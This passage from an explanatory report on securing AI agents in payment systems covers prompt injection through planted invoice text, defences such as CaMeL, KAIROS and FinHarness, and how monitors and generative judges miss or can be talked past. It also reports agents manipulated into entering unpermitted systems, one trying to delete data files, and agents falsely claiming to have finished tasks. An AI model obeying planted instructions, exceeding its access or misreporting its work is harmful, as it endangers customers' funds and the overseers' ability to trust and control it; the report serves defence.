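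In this version, a hijacked model could still name a different approved supplier. If the real supplier has changed banks, payments will go to the old account until an employee updates the record. The criminals' best remaining option is to persuade that employee to replace the supplier's account number with their own.

*A2AS* recommends giving the assistant read-only access and requiring a person to confirm sensitive values such as bank accounts. It also recommends labeling the invoice as external data and telling the model to distrust it, but a hijacked model can ignore the label and the instruction.

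### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a 2025 design, tries to prevent a document from changing the agent's plan. Garby, Gordon and Sands explain in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) that CaMeL builds on an earlier idea of using two models. A privileged model plans the work and issues the tool calls but never reads untrusted data. That data goes to a quarantined model, which can only return values.

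Given the request "Pay the bracket invoice from supplier 017", the privileged model might write a short program:

```
invoice = read_file("brackets-november.pdf")
amount  = quarantined_model("Find the total", invoice)
send_money(supplier="supplier-017", amount=amount)
```

The program is complete before the PDF is opened, so hidden text in the PDF can't add a fourth line, but it could still make the quarantined model return the wrong amount. CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, which labels each value with its source. Under a strict policy, `send_money` rejects any value that comes from an untrusted file, even if the amount is correct.

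Several groups have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks and prompt injections that includes a banking suite. No attack succeeded in the runs below, but CaMeL completed far fewer tasks than the systems it was compared with.

| Rerun | Tasks that CaMeL completed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Garby and colleagues, banking, no attack | 37.5% with each of two models | 67% and 71% with CaMeL's policy checks off |
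| Hempel and colleagues, banking, under attack | 36.1% | 83.3% with no defence |
| *SecureClaw*, all suites, no attack | 29.9% | 60.8% with SecureClaw's own defence |

The second row comes from Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, and the third from *SecureClaw* (2026). Both papers present defences that compete with CaMeL, but Garby and colleagues, who also have a rival system, found a similar drop in completion rate. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give CaMeL's original completion rate as 67% on the whole benchmark. The reruns used other models and adapted the software, so they don't show what caused the drop.

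These percentages are imprecise because the banking suite has only 16 tasks. The 95% confidence interval around 37.5% runs from about 11% to 64%. Completion rates under attack are also too low for every system because, as *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out, some attacks overwrite the bill that the agent has to pay. No defence can complete those tasks, since the necessary information is gone.

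The reruns by Garby and colleagues also indicate that CaMeL's original plan, rather than its policy checks, prevents most attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool that the plan never calls. An agent asked to summarise transactions, for example, has no payment step to hijack. Five attacks succeeded in 622 completed runs without the policy checks, and none succeeded in 588 completed runs with them. The checks thus removed a risk of less than 1% but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. That trade-off would be poor for booking restaurants but could be worthwhile for wire transfers, where a single successful attack might empty an account.

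These attacks are also fairly easy to resist by current standards. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports that a standard AgentDojo attack failed in all 20 attempts on each of two 2026 models with no defences. A determined attacker would adapt the text to the model, so this result doesn't justify removing the controls.

Garby and colleagues built their own agent, Randori, which lets the program explicitly accept particular untrusted values. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the banking tasks. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request.

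This is essentially the same attack as the false invoice. Separating instructions from data doesn't help if the user has told the agent to follow the data. Blocking every value from the file would stop the attack, but it would also stop the legitimate payment. The program can avoid both problems by always taking the account number from the supplier record and accepting the amount from the file once code has matched it to the purchase order.

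Hempel and colleagues recover most of the lost tasks differently. Their system, KAIROS, holds uncertain actions while the agent continues working, and a second model then releases or refuses them. On the banking tasks, KAIROS stopped every attack and completed 82.6% of tasks under attack. But when an attacker repeatedly adapted the planted text, 8.8% of attacks succeeded across three of AgentDojo's suites, again on tasks that give authority to a document. The second model also authorises actions, which an advisory model may not do. KAIROS allows a person to replace the second model, which would be safer for payments.

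### A model advising on payment liquidity

The evidence so far concerns whether a model can be kept from doing harm. In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) asked whether a model's advice is any good. They tested OpenAI's o3 model on liquidity management, in which banks using systems like Fedwire try to keep enough money available during the day to make payments without paying for more than necessary.

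The researchers told the model to act as a bank's cash manager and gave it three situations:

- It had 10 dollars, two 1-dollar payments waiting and a possible urgent payment of 10 dollars in the next period. It chose to delay both small payments.
- It had 10 dollars and payments of 1 and 2 dollars waiting. There was a 90% chance of receiving 2 dollars and a 50% chance of an urgent 10-dollar payment later. It chose to send only the 1-dollar payment.
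- It had to decide how much money to set aside at a cost of 1.5%, given likely incoming payments and a probable urgent payment. It chose 5 dollars.

In ten runs of each of the three situations, the model gave its usual answer ten, nine and eight times respectively. It also remained cautious when the researchers changed the odds in the first situation. It still delayed the small payments in all ten runs when the chance of an urgent payment was only 0.5%, and in seven of ten when it was 0.1%. The prompt gave no cost for delaying the small payments, so it is impossible to calculate whether this caution was sensible.

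Aldasoro and Desai acknowledge that the second answer wasn't fully optimal. Whether the bank sends 1 dollar or 2, it can cover the urgent payment if the expected 2 dollars arrive and falls short if they don't. Sending the 2-dollar payment would therefore have cleared more of the queue for little extra risk.

The third answer was reasonable, but the model's explanation understated the risk. Its reasoning summary put the chance of having to borrow at 0.00045, or about 1 in 2,200, and considered only the case in which both incoming payments failed to arrive. In fact, one missing payment would leave the bank short if the urgent one came up. With a 99% chance of each incoming payment, a 90% chance of the urgent one, and independence between them, the probability is

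0.9 × (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 1.8%

That is about 40 times the model's figure. Setting aside 5 dollars was still a good choice, because setting aside another 5 would have cost 7.5 cents to avoid an expected delay cost of about a quarter of a cent, plus some interest. But a cash manager who relied on the stated probability for a different decision could be badly misled, so ordinary code should do calculations like this.

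In another test, ChatGPT's agent mode answered multiple-choice questions in an online form. One question described several $50 million transfers from a client who usually sent between $1 million and $5 million. The agent tended to ask a human to intervene when a payment looked like fraud or an operational error.

The paper describes five levels of autonomy, from a simple tool to a fully independent agent. Its main experiments concern the second level, an assistant whose recommendations a person carries out. They offer fairly limited evidence about advice, since Aldasoro and Desai didn't compare the answers with those of human cash managers. They offer little evidence about whether a model could execute payments safely, because the researchers wrote all the facts into the prompts, nobody tried to deceive the model, and no money moved. Even the agent that filled in the form had no access to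 a payment system.

### When advice decides the outcome

A model with no credentials can still determine where money goes if it controls what the approver sees. In the second liquidity situation, the cash manager could send nothing, 1 dollar, 2 dollars or both payments. If the model offered only "send 1 dollar" and "send both", it would rule out the 2-dollar option before the manager chose, but the audit log would still show that a person made the decision.

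A model can have the same effect by selecting which facts people see. If it ranks 40 fraud alerts and an analyst has time to read five, the ranking determines which 35 go unread. If its summary of the false invoice leaves out the mismatched account number, the approver has no reason to stop the payment. As Yin notes, a recorded confirmation proves that someone authorised an action but doesn't prove that the action was correct.

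Defences that guard only the agent's actions don't solve this problem. In one test from *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), a user asked an agent to book a particular hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for another hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, including the attacker's recommendation. The security policy allowed this because the reviews were public.

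Tallam and Miller identify the same gap in CaMeL, which controls the inputs to tools but doesn't inspect what the agent tells a person. In a payment system, the agent's note on the bracket invoice might read "Supplier confirmed its new account by phone. Please update the record." An employee who follows that request makes a change that the agent has no permission to make. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security vendor, propose scanning the output for suspicious links and instructions. This would catch crude attacks, but a plausible fake note might look no different from a real one.

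It is more reliable to build the approval screen from the company's records. Code should fill in the payee, the account number, the amount and any mismatch with the invoice, and it should always offer the options to hold or reject the payment. The model's note can appear below, labelled as model-generated. This design does not ensure that approvers read the screen carefully. For alerts, fixed rules can require an analyst to see every case above a certain amount or involving a new account number, regardless of how the model ranks it.

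A model can also decide by leaving something out. If the agent never proposes to pay the bracket invoice, no rule runs and no approver sees it, and the supplier may stop deliveries. The company needs a list of unpaid invoices that comes directly from its purchasing system. Invoices that arrive only by email won't be on that list, so someone has to check the inbox against it from time to time.

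## Adding model-based checks where no fixed rule can be written

Some payments satisfy every fixed rule but should still not go through. A tier of model-based checks is meant to catch them. These checks use a statistical or generative model, so they can miss bad payments and stop good ones.

### Three judgements that resist a fixed rule

One such check is whether a payment fits its stated purpose. Suppose the bracket supplier invoices the manufacturer 18,000 dollars for "technical consulting", and a manager has raised a purchase order for it. A rule can confirm that the order exists and the amounts match, but it can't determine whether a company that makes steel brackets is likely to sell consulting, because nobody can list in advance every service that each supplier might offer.

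Model-based checks can also assess whether a conversation has drifted. A customer might ask a bank's agent about a balance, then about transfer limits, then mention an approval that nobody recorded, and finally request a payment to a new account. Each message looks ordinary by itself. *FraudBench* (2026), which tests banking agents against adaptive fraudsters, therefore compares how agents perform when they see the full conversation with how they perform when they see only the latest message.

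The third question is whether someone is deceiving the customer. If a fraudster persuades a customer to move her savings to a "safe" account, she logs in herself, confirms the payee and intends to send the money, so the identity and mandate checks pass. A rule can delay every first payment to a payee, but most of those payments are genuine.

An agent acting for a customer can fall for the same kind of story. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) scores agents on how much money they lose, what share of doubtful claims they verify and how early they recognise the attack.

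### Fraud scores and generative judges

A fraud score is a number that a statistical model computes from facts about a payment, such as the amount, the time of day and how both compare with the customer's past payments. The model learns from earlier payments that staff have labelled genuine or fraudulent. The bank then applies a fixed rule, such as holding every payment that scores above 0.9.

The fixed threshold makes the rule consistent even when the model's score is wrong. If a new fraud looks nothing like earlier ones, the model may score it at 0.2, and the rule will let it through every time. If the bank retrains the model, a payment that used to score 0.91 might score 0.88 and go through, even though the rule hasn't changed. The bank also can't treat a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of fraud unless it has compared past scores with which payments turned out to be fraudulent.

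Setting the threshold to catch more fraud also raises more false alarms. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) measured this with synthetic payments modelled on real traffic at their company, Gordon AI. Their detectors caught 26% of attacks when allowed to flag about 1% of honest activity, and 69% when allowed to flag 20%. A vendor's detection rate is therefore incomplete without the matching false-alarm rate.

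No reasonable threshold helps with some frauds, and the detectors did no better than chance on eight of the 20 types. In one of these, a genuine seller with the correct account number charges 15% to 70% more than it quoted. Honest prices also change between quote and payment, so the detectors caught 3% of these cases at a setting that flagged 6.5% of honest activity. Each type had only about 30 cases, so the figures for individual types are rough.

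A generative judge is a language model that reads a proposal, and perhaps the conversation that led to it, and returns a verdict with a reason. It can consider an explanation in an email, which most fraud scores don't use. Like the agent's own model, it can give different answers to the same input and is vulnerable to prompt injection.

A threshold on a judge's stated confidence may achieve very little. *trajectory-judge* (2026) compares five automatic judges on records of agents' work. On records without faults, a judge using a 14-billion-parameter model raised no false alarms, while one using an 8-billion-parameter model flagged every record. The smaller judge gave the same confidence, 0.90, for 89% of its verdicts. A rule that acted on any confidence above 0.85 would have acted on at least that share of them, making it useless as a filter.

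Generative judges don't always beat simpler methods. Srivastava and Paul tested a generative judge and a set of fixed text patterns on four kinds of misconduct that can show up in an agent's written reasoning. The judge caught 26% of cases and raised false alarms on 13.3% of honest ones, while the patterns caught 20% with no false alarms. The judge did worst when the agent's stated intention differed from the payment it made, catching 5% of those cases, because it was given only the reasoning. A judge in a payment system should therefore get the payment details from the checkpoint, not from the agent.

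*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that wrongly claim to have finished a task. It scored each model by how often the model ranked a false claim as more suspicious than a true one, so guessing would score 0.5. No generative judge scored above 0.65 on a set of customer-service tasks, but a small classifier trained for the job reached 0.83. The paper recommends using such classifiers to decide what to examine first, and comparing claims directly with the system's records when more is at stake.

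### FinHarness and the FinVault test set

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on simulated financial jobs. It has 31 scenarios, four of them in payments and settlement, with databases that the agent can change. An attack succeeds if it leads the agent to break a rule in the simulated system, regardless of what the agent writes. The test set covers 107 weaknesses, each attacked in eight ways, for a total of 856 attacks, and also includes 107 legitimate requests.

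Three ready-made guard models did poorly on it. The best at detection caught 61.1% of attacks but flagged 29.9% of legitimate requests. The one with the lowest false-alarm rate, 12.2%, caught only 22.1% of attacks.

In *FINHARNESS* (May 2026), Jia, Liu and colleagues tried to do better with FinHarness, a three-part system that checks the agent while it works.

The query monitor scores each message from the user with fixed formulas and no language model. It starts from three signals:

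w = 0.4 × action + 0.3 × amount + 0.3 × product

A request to change something scores higher than a request to read, and amounts above 100,000 yuan and risky products raise the score. A message that scores 0.55 for its action and 0.40 for its amount gets a combined score of 0.34, which counts as uncertain. A score of 0.5 or more counts as unsafe, and signs of pressure or planted instructions are enough on their own to raise the score to 0.85.

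To detect drift, the monitor also compares each message with the earlier ones, looking for things like an approval that nobody gave. It carries the risk forward:

session risk = max(new score, 0.7 × previous session risk)

After one harmless message, a risk score of 0.34 falls to about 0.24 and no longer triggers a warning. After the most serious signs of drift, such as a reference to something that doesn't exist, the monitor stops reducing the score, so an attacker can't lower it by waiting.

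The tool monitor scores each action the agent is about to take. The score depends on how much power the tool has, whether the inputs look abnormal, whether the records contain warning signs, and whether the agent has skipped a step, such as verification before a critical change. FinHarness uses the higher of the two monitors' scores as the risk of that step.

The third part decides which of two generative judges examines the step. It adds up the risk scores of the last five steps and uses GPT-4o mini if the total is at most 1.0, or the larger GPT-4o if it is higher. In one example, a company seeks approval for a doubtful consulting invoice. Each of five steps scores only 0.22, but together they reach 1.10. The agent receives the accumulated evidence and passes the case to a person.

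A judge can label a step safe, uncertain or unsafe. An unsafe label blocks the action, but an uncertain label only adds the evidence to the agent's input, and the agent may still go ahead.

Jia and colleagues compared FinHarness with several alternatives on FinVault's 107 legitimate requests and 107 attacks. The alternatives included two earlier safeguards, GuardAgent and InferAct, which the team adapted for the test.

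| System | Legitimate requests approved | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without added checks | 41.1% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o judging every step | 36.4% | 17.8% |
| FinHarness | 39.3% | 15.0% |
| FinHarness, always using GPT-4o | 37.4% | 8.4% |
| GuardAgent, adapted | 8.4% | 2.8% |
| InferAct, adapted | 8.4% | 0.9% |

FinHarness cut successful attacks from 41 to 16, but its advantage over having GPT-4o judge every step is small enough to be due to chance. Routing mainly reduced use of the larger model, from 646 times in the version that always used it to 138 in FinHarness.

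A 15.0% success rate is still high for a bank. With only 107 attacks, the true rate for attacks like these could be from about 9% to 23%. Criminals can also try more than once, and if each attempt independently had a 15% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be about 56%.

The test used fixed attacks, and an attacker who studied the scoring could probably do better. FinHarness also let through 25% of 24 blunt attempts to plant an instruction, compared with 8.3% for the small judge without the monitors. In one of these cases, the larger judge accepted the attacker's explanation that a forbidden change was a routine correction. Fixed limits are still needed behind a judge that an attacker can persuade. In *APort Vault* (2026), for example, a fixed authorisation check let 25,370 payments through under attack, and none went to a recipient outside the permission.

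With FinHarness, the approval rate for legitimate requests fell from 41.1% to 39.3%. That is a difference of two requests, 44 against 42, and Jia and colleagues advise caution about differences below five percentage points. FinHarness therefore did little measurable harm to legitimate work, but the agent was already failing to approve most of it. At 39.3%, a bank with 1,000 legitimate requests would have about 607 left for staff to handle or for customers to give up on. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, so a current one may complete far more. The bank would have to test the newer model itself, on both legitimate requests and attacks.

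### What happens after a doubtful verdict

The effect of a check depends as much on how the software treats its verdict as on the model. Jia and colleagues also tested LlamaFirewall, a guard system that can request human review of a step. No reviewer was available, so they calculated the results in two ways. When the software treated a review request as advice to the agent, 40.2% of attacks succeeded and the agent approved 50.5% of legitimate requests. If every review request had stopped the case, 5.6% of attacks would have succeeded and the agent would have approved 26.2% of legitimate requests.

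A payment system should treat an uncertain verdict as a reason to pause, since the agent itself may be under attack. But in FinHarness, the judges called 26.4% of steps in legitimate cases uncertain, and a legitimate case had about four judged steps, so pausing at every uncertain step could stop most legitimate cases. A more practical system would collect uncertain verdicts while the agent is reading and pause only when the agent submits a proposal.

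A model's verdict can also go unused. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a food-ordering agent that their company had deployed. Its generative judge wrote notes about suspected faults in 125 of 220 test conversations, but the software that decided whether a conversation passed did not use them, so none of the 125 failed. In an earlier batch, people found 23 distinct defects and the automatic pass/fail check caught none. The judge detected faults within a single message more easily than faults that spanned several, such as losing track of which order the customer had confirmed. The same weakness would matter for detecting drift in a banking conversation, although a food order is a much simpler transaction.

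### PolicyGuide and policies with several steps

Some judgements look vague only because the policy is long. An instruction such as "Verify the customer before changing the payee's details" is easier to check once someone has broken it into steps. In *POLICYGUIDE* (August 2026), Kang, Yu and Hwang used a language model to turn a written policy into a workflow graph, which maps the steps and what may follow each one. They then checked each graph against the policy by hand.

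Before the agent answers each message, a second model finds the customer's place in the graph, moves forward to the first incomplete step, and passes that step to the agent as its next instruction. A customer's statement is enough to establish a choice or consent, but a fact such as eligibility counts only if a tool has confirmed it. Ordinary code stores the position between messages, so the system doesn't depend on the model's memory.

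The main measure is repeated success, the share of tasks the agent completes correctly in all four attempts. PolicyGuide raised the average from 0.42 to 0.62, but results varied widely across the three areas tested.

| Area | Without PolicyGuide | With PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Retail | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Telecoms | 0.19 | 0.61 |

The retail gain could be due to chance. The gain was largest in telecoms, probably because more than half of the policy requirements there depend on the order of steps, compared with about 4% to 5% in the other two domains. Even in telecoms, a separate audit of 160 attempts found that only 56.2% reached the right result through the right steps, up from 17.5%. For a bank, an agent that changes the right account number without verifying the customer has still failed.

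None of these tests involved a bank, but *τ-Knowledge* (2026) describes a test set in a simulated bank with 698 policy documents. The agent has to search them to find both the rules and some of its tools. *Learning on the Job* (July 2026) cites published results in which leading models complete around 25% of tasks on a single attempt, and the best models complete about 40% when given the relevant documents. PolicyGuide's graphs might help with these tasks, but its scores for changing flights don't show that.

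PolicyGuide is also too permissive for payments in its tested form. After it intercepts an unauthorised change, it doesn't intercept another until the customer's next message, so an agent that immediately tries again gets through. If the second model fails, the agent continues without it. Kang and colleagues state that PolicyGuide shouldn't be the only control on high-stakes actions. A bank could enforce the steps that software can verify, such as a completed identity check, as fixed rules in the checkpoint that fail closed. The second model would handle only the steps that need interpretation.

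### One hundred bad payments in a million

Test sets contain far more attacks than ordinary payment traffic does. Half of the cases in the main FinHarness test were attacks. Suppose instead that a bank processes one million payments, of which 100 are bad, and that its check detects 85% of bad payments and raises false alarms on 1% of good ones:

- Of the 100 bad payments, the check catches 85 and misses 15.
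- Of the 999,900 good payments, it flags 9,999.

The bank gets 10,084 alerts, and the share that are correct is

85 / (85 + 9,999) ≈ 0.84%

Only about one alert in 119 concerns a bad payment, even though the check correctly clears 99% of good payments. This happens because the base rate, the share of all payments that are bad, is very low. The 1% of good payments that the check wrongly flags far outnumber the 85% of bad payments that it catches.

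Better detection would hardly help, because even if a check caught all 100 bad payments, fewer than 1% of its alerts would be correct. For half of the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0085%, or one false alarm per nearly 12,000 good payments.

Published figures can mislead when bad cases are more common in the test set than in real payments. *StepShield* (2026) reports a generative judge that caught 95.4% of agents behaving badly and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the rest. Because 8.1% of the test cases were bad, about 60% of the alerts were correct. If one payment in 10,000 were bad, only about one in 590 of the same judge's alerts would be correct.

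A check with so many false alarms may still be worth running. If examining an alert costs 5 dollars, 10,084 alerts cost about 50,400 dollars, and catching 85 frauds of 48,200 dollars each would repay that many times over. For very small payments, reviews can cost more than they save. Srivastava and Paul found a median payment of 0.7 cents in their company's traffic and assumed a cost of one dollar per review, or 143 times that median. They estimate that their detectors would break even at a median payment of about 5 cents. Reviewers also may not stay attentive through thousands of false alarms.

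Using fixed rules to choose which payments the model examines increases the share of alerts that are correct. Suppose 20,000 of the million payments go to recently added payees, and those include 80 of the 100 bad ones. The same check would catch 68 of them and flag about 199 good payments, so roughly one alert in four would be correct. However, the other 20 bad payments would never reach the check.

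### When a check may release a payment

The safest arrangement allows a model-based check only to add restrictions, by denying or escalating payments that the fixed rules would have allowed. If the check misses a fraud, the bank is no worse off than without it, provided nobody has loosened the rules because of it. A false alarm can still do harm, for example by delaying a payroll, but staff can release the payment after reviewing it.

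If a model-based check can approve a payment that the rules have stopped, one mistake is enough to lose the money. Suppose the rules hold 1,000 payments a month for a person to examine, and 20 are bad. A check that wrongly clears 15% of bad payments would release three. At $48,200 each, the loss would be $144,600 a month, and an attacker who learned which inputs get bad payments approved could make it much larger.

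There is a reasonable case for letting a model-based check release small payments that a rule has held only because something looks unusual. For example, a rule might hold a €63 phone bill because the bill is normally €60. If the payee is on the approved list and the payment is within every hard limit, the check could find the price increase in the bill and release the payment without a person. A fixed rule should also cap the total the check releases, for example at €200 a day, to limit the loss from its mistakes. An uncertain or missing verdict should still send the payment to a person.

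The evidence doesn't support giving a model judge much more authority. To show with 95% confidence that a judge wrongly clears fewer than one bad payment in 1,000, a bank would need to test it on about 3,000 bad payments and have it catch every one. The main FinHarness test had 107 attacks, and 16 succeeded. A judge with that record shouldn't release a first wire to a new payee, approve a change of account number or overrule a denial.

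## Deciding when a person must approve a payment

A proposal goes to a person when the rules or the model-based checks hold it. The institution has to decide in advance which proposals to hold. Holding too few lets bad payments go out unseen, but holding too many leaves reviewers less time for each, and they may approve out of habit.

### From approving everything to reviewing afterwards

The most cautious policy is to have a person approve every payment. It suits a company with thirty invoices a week. It also suits any company in its first weeks with a new agent, because staff learn what the agent gets wrong.

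A threshold limits review to larger payments, for example those above 10,000 dollars. It is easy to explain and caps the loss from any single unreviewed payment. But a payment of 9,900 dollars to an account number that changed yesterday goes through without review, while a routine invoice for 10,400 dollars from a supplier of ten years has to wait for approval.

Named triggers deal with this problem. A trigger is a recorded fact, such as a new account number, that requires a person's approval whatever the amount. In SAFR, the Singapore framework, the outcome of a trigger would be "escalate".

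The last option is to let payments go and review them afterwards. Like SAFR's "observe" outcome, this suits only payments that staff can undo.

Most institutions will need a mixture. A reasonable starting set of triggers is below, with the check that each one calls for.

| Trigger | What the approver should check |
|---|---|
| The amount is above the threshold | The purchase order and the delivery record |
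| The account number is new or recently changed | The number itself, by calling the supplier on a phone number from an old contract |
| The invoice and the supplier record show different account numbers | Whether the invoice is genuine, before anyone considers paying it |
| The company may have paid this invoice already | The earlier payment and the bank statement |
| A model-based check is uncertain or gave no verdict | The particular fact that the check couldn't settle |
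| Someone recently changed the agent's model, prompt or tools | Any payment above a lower, temporary threshold |

All of these triggers can be fixed rules based on the institution's own records, although one depends on a model's verdict. The agent's stated confidence is a poor trigger because a hijacked agent can report any figure.

A proposed payment should expire if nobody responds to it, and urgent ones should go to a second approver before they expire. If proposals went through automatically after two hours without a response, an attacker could avoid review by submitting one when the office is closed.

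### How many reviewers a threshold requires

Suppose a bank's agents submit 40,000 proposals a day and the rules escalate 2% of them. That makes 800 reviews. At four minutes each, they take 3,200 minutes, or about 53 hours. A reviewer with seven working hours a day can do 105 of them, so the bank needs eight reviewers. In general,

reviewers = N × e × t / (60 × h), rounded up

where N is the number of proposals a day, e the share escalated, t the minutes per review and h the working hours of each reviewer.

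Lowering the threshold raises e, often steeply, because small payments usually outnumber large ones. The shares in this table are invented, but the pattern is realistic.

| Threshold | Share escalated | Reviews a day | Hours of work | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 2% | 800 | 53 | 8 |
| $5,000 | 5% | 2,000 | 133 | 20 |
| $1,000 | 15% | 6,000 | 400 | 58 |
| None | 100% | 40,000 | 2,667 | 381 |

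If the bank halves the threshold to 5,000 dollars but keeps eight reviewers, each review gets about 100 seconds instead of four minutes, which is too little time to call a supplier. The lower threshold could then make the bank less safe, because the largest payments would get less attention.

Eight reviewers is also a minimum. They would be busy 95% of the time, and any burst of proposals would create a queue. A standard queueing formula, which assumes random arrivals and variable review times, gives a long-run average wait of about nine minutes with eight reviewers and about half a minute with ten. Neither figure allows for holidays or illness. Requiring two approvers for every escalated payment would double the work and raise the minimum to 16.

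The extra reviews are worth their cost only if they find bad payments often enough. Lowering the threshold from 10,000 to 5,000 dollars adds 1,200 reviews a day, and the payments reviewed average perhaps 7,500 dollars. If each review costs 5 dollars, and reviewers catch every bad payment and save the full amount, the reviews cover their cost only when at least one in 1,500 of these payments is bad. If one in 10,000 is bad, the bank would spend 6,000 dollars a day to save 900.

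A trigger can make better use of the same eight reviewers. In the earlier example of a million payments, 2% went to recently added payees, including 80 of the 100 bad ones. At 40,000 proposals a day, reviewing every payment to a new payee would again mean 800 reviews, but about one in 250 would be of a bad payment. A 5-dollar review would pay for itself on payments above about 1,250 dollars.

However, each added trigger can increase the number of reviewers needed. If 2% of proposals are above the threshold and 2% go to new payees, the bank needs 16 reviewers, or somewhat fewer if the two groups overlap. The bank should therefore check every few months which triggers have led to rejections, and consider dropping those that never have.

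The bank can review a random 1% of the 39,200 payments that nobody escalated. This would add 392 reviews a day and require about four more people. If one in 1,000 of those payments were bad, the sample would find one roughly every two and a half days. The money might be gone by then, but the bank would learn that its triggers were missing bad payments.

### The Financial Stability Board's guidance

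The Financial Stability Board (FSB) addressed these choices in non-binding guidance, published as a draft on 10 June 2026 and in final form on 15 October.

The FSB's draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) counts human oversight as meaningful only if people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". The FSB lists six common forms of oversight. They range from a person approving every decision, which it considers suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, to a "kill switch" that halts the system. For highly autonomous systems such as agents, the FSB describes "human-in-command" oversight, in which people set the system's limits and degree of autonomy without approving each action.

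It is stricter about agents that execute financial transactions, especially with customers' funds. The controls it lists include human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value, a person between the agent and the payment system, and an audit trail. It doesn't suggest a value, which is sensible because a 10,000 dollar payment is large for a café and small for a car maker.

More than 120 organisations and individuals responded, including JPMorgan Chase, Visa, Mastercard and the campaign group Finance Watch, according to the FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026). The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), which represents large financial firms, sent one of the more detailed industry replies. In its letter of 21 July, GFMA (2026) supported most of the draft but objected to any wording that could require human oversight of every use. It argued that for lower-risk and internal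 uses, automated controls and alerts may work equally well and be easier to sustain than manual reviews that add nothing. It also wanted supervisors to judge oversight by whether it works rather than by whether a review step formally exists.

GFMA has an interest in lighter requirements, but its second point could make supervision stricter. A bank would fail such a test if it could show only that someone clicked "approve".

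The final version is more specific about agents. In it, the FSB says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and that more intensive oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. The FSB attributed the changes to feedback on the draft, financial firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that the intensity of oversight should depend on how important and risky the use is, and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is.

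A payments team could apply this by ranking its agents. An agent that sweeps cash between one customer's accounts might need approval only for unusual amounts, while one that pays suppliers by wire would need it for every new payee. A case study in DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) also supports letting triggers respond to an agent's behaviour as well as to amounts. A large life insurer found in testing that its agents could be manipulated into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one tried to delete data files. A payment threshold would not have detected this behaviour.

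The FSB also dropped its comparison of agents to employees. In June it had suggested adapting human-resources controls to agents in a way that "treats them as synthetic employees". GFMA asked it to focus on accountability and traceability instead. In its final guidance, the FSB tells firms to recognise that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

A company might let a clerk approve larger payments after a year without mistakes because the clerk will probably be much the same person next year, but an agent can change overnight. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final report's warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A good record therefore applies only to the configuration that produced it, so a recent change to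 the agent should be one of the triggers for human approval.

### Two Citigroup payments that several people checked

Approval by more than one person is an old control in banking. Two errors at Citigroup, neither involving an AI agent, show how it can fail.

In August 2020, Citibank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon on behalf of the lenders. On August 11 it meant to send them about 7.8 million dollars in interest, but it also sent them almost 900 million dollars of its own money, enough to repay the whole loan three years early.

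Citibank required three people to handle such a payment, according to Judge Jesse Furman's February 2021 decision in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*. A contractor in India entered it, a second contractor there checked the entry, and a Citibank manager in Delaware approved it.

To pay the interest as they intended, staff had to record the loan in the bank's software as if Revlon were repaying it, while diverting the principal to an internal account. The diversion required three settings, but the first contractor used only one, which all three people believed was enough. The software then displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, without stating how much, and nothing looked wrong because the interest was supposed to leave.

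Staff noticed the error the next day. Some lenders returned the money when Citibank asked, but others kept about $500 million, and Furman ruled that they could keep it. An appeals court overturned his ruling in September 2022, more than two years after the payment.

The approvers did look at the transaction, but more care might not have helped, because they were comparing the entry with their own understanding of the software and they shared the same misunderstanding. Three reviewers who each miss one error in ten will all miss the same error only once in 1,000 if their mistakes are independent, but if they miss it for the same reason, the second and third reviewers add almost nothing. Comparing the total leaving the bank with the interest due would have caught the error even if nobody understood the settings.

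The second error was larger but did less harm. In February 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Citigroup had credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280 in April 2024. The original payment had got stuck after a sanctions check, so an employee entered it by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field came pre-filled with 15 zeros, which the employee was supposed to delete but didn't.

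A second employee, assigned to check the transaction, missed it too. A third noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit appeared, and the bank reversed the credit several hours later. No money left Citigroup, which said its other controls would have stopped any from leaving.

The third employee may have been no more careful than the other two, since a balance that is wrong by $81 trillion is hard to overlook, while a long row of zeros on an unfamiliar screen may be easy to miss. A person shouldn't have been needed to catch this error, because the amount was more than 30 times Citigroup's total assets and even a very generous fixed limit would have rejected it.

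An AI agent in a payment system takes the place of the first contractor. If the approver sees only the agent's account of the payment, both can be wrong for the same reason, as Citibank's staff were.

### Why reviewers defer to a recommendation

Approvers may also defer too readily to an agent's proposal, because it is already a recommendation to pay and people tend to rely too much on automated advice. Psychologists call this automation bias, and the FSB's draft lists it among the problems that oversight should prevent.

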